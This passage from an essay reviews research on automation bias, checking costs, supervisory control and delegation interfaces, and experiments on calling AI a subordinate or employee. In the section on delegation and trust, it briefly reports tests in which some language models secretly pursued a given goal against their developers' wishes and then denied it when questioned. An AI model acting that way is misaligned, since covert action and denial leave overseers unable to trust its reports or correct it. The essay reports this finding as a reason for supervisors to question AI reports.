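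The meta-analysis also recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size. A more serious objection, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) raised in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and these four gave little support to the theory. More automation improved airline pilots' routine performance, worsened that of military personnel on an unfamiliar task, and made no difference in the other two experiments. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

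The two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, then ran their own test. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of automation. More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of failures, and it raised their situation awareness, but it did not reduce their workload.

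Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself is wrong, whereas in the simulator a valve stuck and the computer guiding the crew kept working. Good automation, they argued, should help in such an emergency. They added that the test of situation awareness asked which readings were important rather than what the readings were, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The crews reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

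The reply's argument about the valve is persuasive. A crew that handles a stuck valve well with a working computer might do badly if the computer wrongly showed the valve as shut. But this shows only that one experiment was a poor test. The trade-off is well supported for students doing fairly simple tasks, while evidence is still missing on whether it applies to trained crews, who may have habits that protect them.

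### What airline pilots report

Some of those habits appear in *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010), which surveyed 273 pilots at a large US airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft, about their attitudes to automation and how they coped with it. Many said they deliberately distrusted it. "I use automation but I don't trust it," one wrote. Others called out each mode change so that both pilots would notice it, or compared the computer's arrival times and fuel figures with their own.

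Two of the pilots thought of the automation as something like a subordinate. One treated it as "a student pilot", and another treated it like "a bad copilot" and watched everything it did while it changed modes, when errors were common. Both linked thinking of it as a weak junior with watching it more closely, as the proposal predicts. But they may have watched closely because they had seen the automation fail, and chosen the image afterwards to describe what they already did. The proposal also describes a capable junior, not a bad one, and an operator may watch a junior who seems capable much less.

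The pilots' accounts of their colleagues were less reassuring. One, who had flown jets for 36 years and tested other pilots, wrote that most of them didn't check the automation against basic instrument readings. People may describe their own habits more generously than other people's, and the survey included no observations of pilots flying.

About 85 percent of the pilots said they flew by hand as much as weather and tiredness allowed. Bhana found that, of the 245 who said when they switched on the autopilot after take-off, only 9 percent did so by 10,000 feet, while nearly half waited until about 18,000. Flying by hand kept them in practice, but it could also take less effort than checking the automation. Watching automation means reading and interpreting displays, whereas an experienced pilot corrects the aircraft's pitch almost without thinking. Several pilots therefore switched the automation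 off when programming it became too much work.

### How skill fades

A third of the 105 pilots who commented on automation in general mentioned a loss of flying skill. An operator with less skill is less likely to spot an error. In the earlier example, a check that catches 80 percent of errors saves 3.2 units when the machine is wrong in 2 percent of cases. If lack of practice lowers the catch rate to 40 percent, the same check saves only 1.6 units and is no longer worth doing. The operator then has a good reason to check less, which further reduces practice.

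Some skills fade faster than others. *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (Inside Science, 2014) describes a study in which NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation, made instruments fail and asked the pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the computer. They usually noticed when an instrument looked wrong but were not good at working out why. Tracking position and diagnosing faults are the skills a supervisor of automation needs most. Pilots seemed to keep these skills better when they actively followed what the automation was doing, though the study did not track anyone's skills over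 the years.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It compared examinations that doctors carried out without the AI before and after its introduction. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648.

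The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognize an adenoma within three months. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively without them. But the study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have changed. The centres did almost 1,400 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The result is a reason for concern about AI in medicine, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline.

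### Reviewing the work of AI

Researchers can separate these causes in experiments by controlling who receives wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, and some of these were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
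|---|---|---|
| Little | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Moderate | 81 percent | 25 percent |
| Extensive | 82 percent | 46 percent |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups' accuracy was almost identical, so a hospital that saw only routine results could not have told which radiologists could catch an error.

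Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect among 44 doctors in Pakistan who diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received unaltered advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average scores were about 85 percent in the first group and 73 percent in the second. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, so knowing that such systems make mistakes did not fully protect them.

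Better AI can make its users less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of higher or lower quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, were more likely to accept its choice automatically, and made less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse AI. The checking rule predicts that people will check a better machine less, but someone who follows the rule correctly should not get worse results for the same effort. These recruiters seem to have reduced their effort by more than the AI's quality justified.

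### Is "complacency" a fair word?

An operator can miss a failure without being careless. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can watch everything at once, so a sensible operator checks each part of a system according to how often it fails and how much those failures matter. Even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less than this ideal operator would, but many experiments only counted missed failures.

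The checking rule supports their argument. If the machine in the example is wrong in 1 percent of cases, checking 1,000 cases costs 2,000 units but saves only 1,600 by catching eight of the ten errors. The operator is therefore right not to check, even though all ten errors go uncaught. Anyone who investigated one of those errors would find that the operator had not checked, and might easily call it complacency.

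Alberdi and colleagues (2009) add that what looks like complacency may come from the difficulty of deciding under uncertainty. How people use a computer's help depends on the case, their skill and the computer's design. A radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow may reasonably take the absence of a computer mark as evidence that the shadow is harmless. If it turns out to be cancer, the radiologist made the error after weighing the evidence, so a reminder to be more vigilant would not have helped much.

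The objection is strong against experiments with frequent failures and no real losses. In the 1993 study, for example, participants had to divide their attention among three tasks, and nobody calculated how often they should have looked at the gauges. The objection is much weaker for the *Royal Majesty*. Suppose comparing the two receivers took $10 worth of an officer's time and would always have exposed a fault. With $7 million at stake, the comparison was worth making if it had more than a one in 700,000 chance of preventing such a loss, even without counting the danger to the people on board.

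Checking too little can still be reasonable for the operator if someone else bears the loss. A reviewer puts in all the time and effort a check takes but may bear only a small part of the damage from a missed error. If the reviewer in the example bears 50 of the 200 units, checking is worthwhile for that person only when the machine is wrong in more than 5 percent of cases, four times the threshold for the organization. A manager who sets a tight deadline widens the gap by making the time for each check harder to spare.

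## What does it mean to treat automation as a subordinate?

Engineers compared automation to a supervisor's staff long before there were AI agents. They used the comparison to decide how people should instruct machines and what machines should report back.

### Where the idea came from

Supervisory control grew out of research in the 1960s by William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on how a person on Earth might operate a mechanical arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to make the round trip, so an operator steering the arm directly would have to move it a little, wait to see the result and move it again. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed leaving short stretches of work to a computer beside the arm. The operator would set a goal for each stretch and step in only between stretches.

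In their 1978 study, Sheridan and Verplank applied the idea to undersea work, where murky water and poor communication cause similar problems and where deep diving was killing people. They proposed a computer that would do part of the work under a person's direction, because fully autonomous robots were beyond the technology of the time. Their model was a supervisor who gives staff general orders, leaves them to work out the details and receives a summary of the results.

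*Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, by Brooks and Sheridan, describes a computer-controlled arm named SUPERMAN. The operator dealt with the unpredictable parts of a task, and a "subordinate machine" did the well-defined ones. To take a nut off a bolt, for example, the operator put the arm's hand on the nut and started a stored program. The arm gave the nut a half turn and pulled. If it met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back and turned it again.

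Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, likened the advisory part of a system to an organization's research staff, and the part that carries out orders to its command staff. The supervisor's work was to plan, instruct the machine, monitor it, notice when it failed or finished, intervene when necessary and learn from experience. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay on the field up to 1985, said outright that a person directing a distant robot plays the same role as the supervisor of a human subordinate in an organization. He thought the last job left to the person might be deciding what counts as a good result.

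Christopher Miller, who designs control systems for unmanned vehicles, uses the wording closest to the idea of automation as a subordinate. In *Delegation Architectures*, he compares the operator to "a human supervisor dealing with intelligent subordinates". But Miller and Sheridan used the comparison mainly to design systems. It is an inference from their work that operators who think this way will tolerate a machine's faults and still watch for them.

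### How delegation works

Miller lists six requirements for delegation. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility and enough authority to match it. The supervisor can give instructions in as much detail as the situation needs, and knows what the subordinate can and can't do. The subordinate knows the field of work. The two share a language for talking about tasks. Each act of delegation sets limits within which the subordinate may decide alone.

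Miller treats knowing the subordinate's limits as a condition of good delegation, and says a supervisor who doubts the subordinate's ability should give more explicit instructions and watch more closely. Thinking of a machine as a subordinate doesn't by itself teach operators its limits, and they often fail to learn them from use.

The shared language starts from a hierarchy of tasks. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of "Overfly target", which means sending an unmanned aircraft close to a target to take pictures. This task consists of getting an aircraft airborne, flying to the target, photographing it and ending the mission. Flying to the target is further divided into waypoints. An operator can order the whole mission, one stage at a time or each waypoint separately.

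Miller describes five kinds of instruction, each of which puts a different duty on the machine. Applied to a mission to photograph a bridge, they might look like this:

| Instruction | Example | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a clear picture of the bridge by noon | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | Fly these waypoints, then take a picture | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
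| Constraint | Stay away from the town | Avoid the town, or report that it can't |
| Stipulation | Pass through this meeting point | Do so, or report that it can't |
| Policy | A late picture is bad, but flying over the town is worse | Choose the option with the best overall score |

Suppose an operator sends a drone to photograph a bridge, but low cloud covers it. If the drone has been given the goal of photographing the bridge, it should fly lower or wait for a gap. If it has been given only a flight plan, it should fly its waypoints and bring back a picture of cloud. That picture is useless, but the drone followed its plan correctly, so the operator needs to change the instruction before blaming the drone.

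A policy suits a supervisor who can't foresee the circumstances. Miller's team built one that shared out scarce communications capacity on a battlefield according to the commander's priorities. The machine should add up the penalties for each option and choose the lowest total. Suppose the penalty is 4 points for a late picture, 6 for flying over the town and 3 for returning low on fuel. A direct route over the town totals 6 points, and a detour that makes the aircraft late and low on fuel totals 7, so the machine should fly over the town. If the supervisor raises the penalty for the town to 8, the machine should take the detour. The supervisor can change the route without specifying a new one, which saves effort but makes the machine's choice harder to predict.

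### A mission in Playbook

Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman developed these ideas into delegation interfaces, which let an operator choose how much of a task to hand over and how detailed the instructions should be. Their best-known example, Playbook, borrows from team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and the players know roughly what to do but work out the details themselves.

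One prototype planned missions for unmanned combat aircraft. According to Miller, preparing an attack on an airfield went as follows:

1. The operator chose "Airfield Denial" from three types of mission. The software already held a general outline of this play, in which aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and may also have to suppress air defences.
2. The operator marked four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. These were stipulations, because any plan had to include them.
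3. The operator could then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to an automated planner, including the choice of aircraft.
4. An operator who wanted more control could open any part of the play and fill in details. For the flight in, for example, the operator could choose whether the aircraft flew in formation or spread out.
5. The planner completed whatever the operator had left open. If it couldn't find a workable plan, perhaps because the target was too far away for the fuel on board, it reported this.

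An operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. The prototype accepted plans and stipulations but not yet goals or prohibitions, and operators couldn't invent new types of mission. It planned missions before take-off, and Miller notes that to supervise a mission in progress, the software would have to keep checking whether the plan could still succeed and warn the operator of equipment failures or headwinds that threatened it.

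### Three ways to give a subordinate more autonomy

Miller distinguishes three parts of a subordinate's autonomy, one of which is how detailed the instructions are, and illustrates them with an assistant who books business travel.

An assistant has more autonomy when the task is broader, fewer choices need approval, and the assistant controls more resources. Being told to get the boss to Los Angeles on Monday leaves more to the assistant than being told which website to use and to look for a non-stop flight. An assistant who hands over a finished itinerary has more autonomy than one who must clear every choice, and permission to spend $5,000 gives more freedom than a limit of $100.

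For approvals, Miller proposes seven levels of authority, which overlap with Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation. Six of them involve handing something over. With an aircraft's route as the task, they are:

| Authority | What the machine may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Choose and fly a route without telling anyone |
| Inform | Choose and fly a route, then report it |
| Override | Start flying its chosen route unless the supervisor steps in |
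| Approval | Propose a route and fly it once the supervisor agrees |
| Recommend | Suggest routes, leaving the supervisor to choose one and decide who flies it |
| Monitor | Comment on a route the supervisor is planning |

At the seventh level, "None", the supervisor keeps the whole task. The level can also vary within one mission. Miller suggests that a machine might need approval to launch an aircraft, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only recommend how to photograph it. An operator who has learned where a machine is weak can therefore limit its authority there and still use its help elsewhere.

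A machine that needs approval for each of 12 waypoints interrupts its operator 12 times, while one that submits the whole route interrupts once. Those extra interruptions could make a good machine not worth using under the cost rule for delegation. The operator also might not check all 12 waypoints carefully, as the nearly automatic approval of coding agents' requests suggests.

### What experiments on delegation interfaces found

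Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game in which a person commands a team of robots to capture an opposing team's flag. Participants could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both. In the first of three experiments, the opponent could unpredictably attack or defend, and the delegation interface helped participants win more often and finish sooner. In the second, participants performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported slightly more workload. In the third, flexible interfaces worked better than restricted ones when participants commanded four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

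The result with eight robots suggests that deciding how to delegate is work in itself. An operator with little time may not benefit from having more ways to instruct a machine.

Prepared plays also carry a risk of misuse. An operator used to calling a play may call it when it doesn't fit, or may have lost the skill to manage without one. Shaw and colleagues (2010) tested this in a simulation where participants controlled three unmanned aircraft with different levels of delegation. The participants faced an unexpected event that the higher-level plays did not suit, so they had to use manual control. Those who could use the highest-level plays and also revert to manual control responded to the event fastest and performed better overall, whether the task load was light or heavy.

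This is encouraging because operators did not seem helpless when the plays no longer fit the situation. Perhaps the plays saved them enough effort to notice the event sooner. But the simulation was a mild test, since it was short and included only one kind of event. Operators might do much worse with a play that looked suitable but was slightly wrong, or after months of the plays always working.

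Parasuraman and Miller co-wrote the reports on both sets of experiments, so the evidence comes largely from the people who developed the approach. The experiments also compared interfaces rather than operators' attitudes. An operator could call plays successfully while thinking of them as buttons, so the results support giving operators flexible control more than they support treating automation as a subordinate.

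### What delegation does for trust

Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, argues that delegation can help operators judge a machine more accurately, because an explicit instruction makes clear what goal the machine should serve. If the result is wrong, the operator can ask whether the machine received the instruction, whether it interpreted the instruction as intended, and whether it was capable of the task. Each problem needs a different remedy, and only a lack of capability is a reason to stop delegating the task.

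An operator who has given an instruction also knows what to look for. Miller gives the example of an anaesthetist who supervises several junior colleagues at once. The anaesthetist reviews each plan, receives routine updates and expects to be interrupted only when something departs from the plan. This saves attention, but it relies on the subordinates to notice and report the departure.

Miller describes delegation as a kind of contract in which the supervisor agrees not to blame a subordinate who stays within the instructions. This makes the proposal more exact about which errors an operator should tolerate, regardless of how embarrassing they look. The operator should not lose trust in a machine that followed its instructions, even if the outcome was bad, but should lose some trust in one that broke them without reporting it.

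Nobody can put everything into an instruction. In American football, a "Hail Mary" is a long, hopeful pass toward players who have run far down the field. The captain who calls it doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot their opponents, because everyone knows the rules of the game and of society. Miller calls this shared knowledge a "backplane". People rely on it whenever they delegate, but machines may have little of it.

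Sheridan's 1984 report gives an early example of the problem, from research where people and a computer planned a vehicle's path together. Someone reviewing the computer's best path might find that it violated a constraint they had expected it to meet. Sheridan suggested adding the constraint and trying again. Repeating this a few times could improve the plan, but only if the person noticed what was wrong with it.

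Designers can build in some shared rules. Miller mentions unmanned aircraft that return to a set point when they lose the control signal, and suggests that a planner warn the pilot before carrying out a play that would leave too little fuel. But the unstated rules can never be complete, so he does not present delegation as a cure for badly calibrated trust.

Miller also thought that delegating to machines avoids one cause of mistrust between people, because machines had "to date at least" never deliberately misled a supervisor. That is no longer a safe assumption. In tests that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reported in December 2024, some language models secretly acted against their developers' wishes to pursue a goal they had been given, then denied it when questioned. Supervisors of AI agents have to consider whether a report is honest as well as correct.

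### The four ingredients of the frame

Telling operators to treat a machine as a subordinate can change at least four of their beliefs, and each change could affect their reliance on the machine differently.

Expected competence is how well the operator thinks the machine will perform. The subordinate frame implies that the machine is capable but not expert, which covers a wide range of competence. In a 1997 study, the National Research Council compared the operator of an automated system to a mother who tries to foresee problems for a child, gives very explicit instructions and watches while the child acts. Most people would check a child's work more often than an experienced assistant's, though both are subordinates.

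Authority is the operator's right to set limits and overrule the machine. It can be missing even when the machine seems subordinate. At Miller's "Inform" level, the supervisor learns what the machine has done but can't stop it, so the supervisor's authority ends with the decision to delegate. This is sometimes sensible. Nuclear plant operators were too slow and unreliable under the stress of a major event, so the industry, the National Research Council notes, made it standard practice to automate any safety action needed within ten minutes of one, with the operator watching but not intervening.

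Responsibility means that the operator answers for the result. An operator can have responsibility without authority, as when a manager blames a reviewer for errors in work the reviewer had no time or power to stop. An operator who has authority without responsibility has less reason to use that authority carefully.

The chance to instruct and correct is the operator's ability to change what the machine does, in advance or afterwards. Fighter pilots have very little of this ability with Auto-GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system, because they can't tell it how to recover the aircraft.

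Expected competence and responsibility can have opposite effects on the value of checking. In the earlier example, a missed error lost 200 units, and a check used 2 units and had an 80 percent chance of catching an error. The next table shows how much a check saves on average for operators who expect different error rates and bear either all or half of the loss.

| Error rate the operator expects | Saving if the operator bears the whole loss | Saving if the operator bears half |
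|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 percent | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 percent | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Checking is worthwhile for the operator whenever it saves more than 2. An operator who expects 2 percent errors checks only when bearing the whole loss, while one who expects 4 percent checks even when bearing only part of it. If the word "subordinate" makes a machine sound more capable than "tool" would, it could reduce checking even as it reminds operators that they are responsible. A study that changes only the label can't show whether operators changed their beliefs about the machine's ability or about their own responsibility.

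Being able to correct a machine can also mislead operators. The forecasting experiments suggested that people may value having a say even when it does little to correct errors.

### How a machine differs from a junior colleague

Anyone who compares machines with staff assumes that the machines share some habits of good subordinates. Learning from correction, reporting problems and answering for mistakes are particularly important to a supervisor.

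A junior colleague usually remembers a correction and applies it to similar cases, which a fixed program can't do. An AI agent may follow a correction for the rest of a session but lose it by the next, unless it has lasting memory or someone adds the correction to its standing instructions.

Reporting is essential to Miller's account, because every kind of instruction except a policy requires the machine to report what it can't do. But a machine can report only the problems it detects. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* detected that it had lost its signal, but the crew missed its brief warning. Other machines give no sign when they are wrong.

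A subordinate who reports its own failures needs less checking. Suppose two subordinates each fail at 10 tasks in 100. One reports eight of its failures and hands over the other 92 tasks as finished, two of them wrong. The other reports only one failure and hands over 99 tasks, nine of them wrong. They are equally competent, but the second one's finished work is wrong about four times as often. An operator used to staff who admit when they are stuck could badly underestimate how much checking is needed for a machine that doesn't report its failures.

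A machine also doesn't answer for its errors as a person does. An employee may worry about a reprimand or a lost reputation, and so have a reason to take care that the supervisor doesn't have to provide, but a machine has no such worry. The frame can accommodate this difference because it makes the operator responsible for the work. But the operator should not count on a machine for the caution that personal responsibility encourages in people.

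Supervision has weaknesses even when the subordinates are people. The National Research Council points out that a boss may not know in any detail what employees are doing, and that each layer of middle management can leave the boss knowing less. An operator whose AI agent directs other agents is in a similar position. The proposal's third premise, that supervisors expect weaknesses and work around them, describes good supervisors, but an operator could just as easily copy a distant one.

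### The case for interdependence

Some researchers object to the hierarchy itself. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues argue that people and machines working together must be able to predict and direct one another and keep a shared understanding of the situation. On this view, anyone who divides the work into the supervisor's tasks and the machine's tasks overlooks how much each depends on the other during the work.

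In the bridge mission, for example, the operator may hand over the whole flight, but the aircraft's software may be unable to detect that the picture shows the wrong bridge, which the operator would see at once. The operator depends on the aircraft for its fuel state and position. If the interface sends only a final report, both lose information that would have prevented a mistake.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned this idea into a design method in *Coactive Design*. For each part of a task, designers ask who could do it, who could help and what each would need to know. They make sure each party can observe the other, predict what it will do and influence it. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people and software agents collected coloured blocks together. Giving the agents more autonomy eventually made the joint results worse when the design neglected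 how people and agents depended on each other. The experiment was small, but its result fits the wider evidence that operators lose track of highly automated systems.

Much of this is compatible with delegation, since good supervisors also exchange information with their staff, and Miller allows the supervisor and subordinate to negotiate a plan. The main disagreement is over what the machine should do when an instruction is bad. Miller says that spotting a harmful or mistaken instruction may be helpful but is not the subordinate's responsibility. Someone who sees the machine as a team member would expect it to point out the problem. The question hardly arises for a simple pump controller, but an AI agent that can recognize a likely mistake is much less useful if it carries out the instruction without mentioning it.

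Teamwork also has a drawback. If the operator and the automation can direct each other, the operator may be unsure who has the final say, and each may leave the checking to the other. Treating automation as a subordinate at least makes it clear that the operator has to catch the errors.

### The role Anthropic describes for its models

AI developers now try to shape how a machine behaves towards the people who instruct it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training them, sets out whose instructions the model should follow and how far. Anthropic comes first, then "operators", meaning here the companies and individuals who build products with the model, and then users. Under it, the model should treat an operator's instructions much like those of a fairly but not unconditionally trusted manager or employer. Like a new employee, it should follow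 reasonable instructions even if the operator gives no reasons.

Anthropic also expects more initiative than Miller required of a subordinate. The model should point out when a course of action seems mistaken but respect the decision of the person in charge, and it should be honest about what it did and how sure it is. It may refuse to take part in what it judges wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to undermine legitimate human oversight. The constitution acknowledges that the employee comparison is imperfect, since the model isn't paid and can't quit as a person could.

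This description covers all four ingredients of the frame to some degree, but from the machine's side. It sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and the model may not always behave that way. It also doesn't determine how users see the model, and they may differ on whether to treat the same work as a junior's draft or an expert's answer.

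## Does calling a machine a subordinate or an employee change how people treat its work?

The same AI output can be presented as the work of a tool, an employee or a teammate. To test whether these labels matter, researchers randomly give people different descriptions of the same machine or piece of work, so any difference between the groups comes from the description or from chance. Two such experiments bear most directly on describing a machine as a subordinate. One used robots in a laboratory, and the other had managers review faulty documents.

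### A robot as subordinate, peer or supervisor

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) asked 292 students to collect parts for a company that supposedly made remote-control devices. Each student worked for about 20 minutes with a partner called Chip. The student read out an item from a list, Chip said which cabinet and drawer it was in, and the student fetched it and put it in a bin on Chip's tray. They needed each other because Chip had no lists and could not open drawers.

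Chip was a man for about a third of the students and a robot on wheels for the rest. The robot had either a face, hair and a denim shirt or a plain metal casing. The same man played the human Chip and secretly steered and spoke for both robots, using one script. About a fifth of the students who worked with a robot doubted that it was acting on its own, but leaving them out did not change the pattern of results.

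Written instructions told each student that Chip was their subordinate, peer or supervisor. The man playing Chip did not know which, so he could not adjust his behaviour to fit the label. Students later rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they had led the work. The average was 4.5 with a subordinate, 4.4 with a peer and 3.6 with a supervisor. Students felt they had led less when Chip was called a supervisor, but calling Chip a subordinate instead of a peer made almost no difference.

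Hinds and colleagues built five problems into the task, such as a drawer with 11 bright green connectors when the list called for 12. To measure reliance, they checked video recordings for whether students consulted Chip about these problems when Chip had better information. Afterwards they gave every student the same invented scores, from 72 to 100 percent for the four bins, so that everyone saw both success and failure. Students then answered questions about how responsible they had felt, how much credit Chip deserved and how much Chip was to blame for errors.

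For the two robots together, the averages were as follows. Reliance is on a five-point scale and the other measures are on seven-point scales.

| Robot's role | Reliance | Student's own responsibility | Credit to robot | Blame on robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.94 | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.80 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.74 | 4.08 | 3.83 |

The robot's status did not significantly affect reliance or responsibility, but it did affect credit and blame. Students gave a robot supervisor less credit and more blame than a robot peer or subordinate, although all the robots followed the same script. Hinds and colleagues suggest that students resented a supervisor whose skills and authority did not match its title. A subordinate received about as much blame as a peer, so the difference in blame seems to come more from the supervisor title than from the subordinate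 title.

Appearance affected responsibility more than status did. Students felt more responsible with the machine-like robot than with the human-like one, by 5.02 to 4.64, while their reliance on the two did not differ significantly. The highest rating came from students whose partner was a machine-like subordinate:

| Partner | Subordinate | Peer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.65 | 4.85 | 4.95 |
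| Human-like robot | 4.62 | 4.68 | 4.60 |
| Machine-like robot | 5.24 | 4.92 | 4.88 |

Students whose machine-like robot was called a subordinate felt significantly more responsible than the other five robot groups combined. This comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect, because three of those five groups had the human-like robot, which made students feel less responsible whatever its title. Among the three groups with the machine-like robot, responsibility was about 0.3 points higher when the robot was called a subordinate, a difference that could easily be chance with 32 or 33 people in each group. The label made no difference with the human-like robot, and students with a human subordinate felt slightly less responsible than those with a human supervisor.

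Students who relied more on Chip did not feel noticeably less responsible (the correlation was −0.06). This is encouraging for the proposal, which works only if operators use a machine's help while still answering for the result. However, almost everyone consulted Chip, and average reliance was 4.58 out of 5, so reliance varied too little for a correlation to be easy to detect. Hinds and colleagues also expect people who feel responsible to look harder for mistakes, but they did not test this.

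### Managers and an "AI employee"

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, measured checking directly. They gave managers in human resources and finance five documents containing deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and the finance managers reviewed budgets. Everyone in the same field had the same documents, but the researchers gave three accounts of where they came from:

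- The manager had used an AI tool to draft them.
- ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.
- Alex, a human employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them.

The main measure of accuracy combined two figures. Recall is the share of the errors that a manager flagged, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The combined score, called F1, is high only if both are high:

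F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. Recall is 35 percent (7 of 20), precision is 70 percent (7 of 10), and F1 is about 0.47, or 47 on a scale of 100.

Across all 813 managers in the final sample, calling the AI an employee had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought they were reviewing an AI tool's work scored 48 on average, and the AI employee label changed that average by less than half a point. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 3, so a large effect on managers in general is unlikely.

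Some managers may not have noticed the description, in which case it would have had little effect on them. When the researchers later asked who had drafted the documents, 76 percent of the AI tool group answered correctly, compared with about 89 percent of the AI employee group.

### Where the label did matter

Wiles and colleagues expected the label to matter most where people already took the idea of an AI employee seriously. About a week before the experiment, they surveyed 1,261 managers, including the 813 who later took part. In the survey, 31 percent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organization listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts.

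Among managers from organizations with such charts, the AI employee label made a considerable difference:

| Outcome | With the AI tool label | Change with the AI employee label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, out of 100 | 44 | −7 |
| Managers who requested another review when it could cost them | 50 percent | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to themselves, out of 100 | 51 | −9 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI, out of 100 | 19 | +8 |

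Among the other managers, neither accuracy nor requests for another review changed significantly.

Managers with these charts flagged about 37 percent of the errors when they thought a tool had written the documents and about 30 percent when they thought an AI employee had. The employee label made their checking worse, but they missed most of the errors either way, so an organization that changed only the label would still have a serious problem with its reviews.

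The word "employee" alone does not explain the difference. When managers from these organizations reviewed the work of Alex, the human employee, they were if anything 5 points more accurate than with the AI tool, and 14 points less likely to ask for another review. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an AI employee falls between a tool and a human subordinate. Managers felt less responsible for its work than for a tool's output, but did not review it as they would a human subordinate's.

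Wiles's explanation, in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, is that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet usually see the mistake as their own, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to blame Steve. Krass gives a real example from the research in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* At one manager's organization, people ask why "Kevin", an AI agent, made a mistake, even though people chose to use it and remain responsible for what it does.

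However, feeling less responsible may not explain why managers were less accurate. Wiles and colleagues found that in organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI employee label shifted about 6 points of accountability from managers to the AI, but accuracy stayed the same. Managers there seem to have checked the work just as well while feeling less responsible for it. As in the robot experiment, how responsible people felt did not reliably predict what they did.

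### How strong is the evidence?

The difference between the two kinds of organization would be more convincing if Wiles and colleagues had committed to that comparison before seeing the data. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the study's public registration, lists error detection and requests for review among the main outcomes. It also lists three characteristics to balance across the groups: the managers' field, how often they reviewed work and how often they used AI. It does not mention organization charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included the comparison.

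Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance. The March 2026 draft of the paper reports comparisons by organization chart, daily use of AI, industry and size. If the label made no difference in any of these comparisons, and they were independent, the chance of at least one accuracy result as statistically strong as the one for organization charts would be about 12 percent. For requests for another review, the chance would be less than 2 percent. The evidence that the label led some managers to ask for more review is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them less accurate. The evidence is weakest for accountability, where the difference between the two kinds of organization was significant only at the 10 percent level.

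The group was also fairly small. If managers with AI agents on their charts made up 23 percent of the final sample, the same share as in the survey, each condition had about 60 of them.

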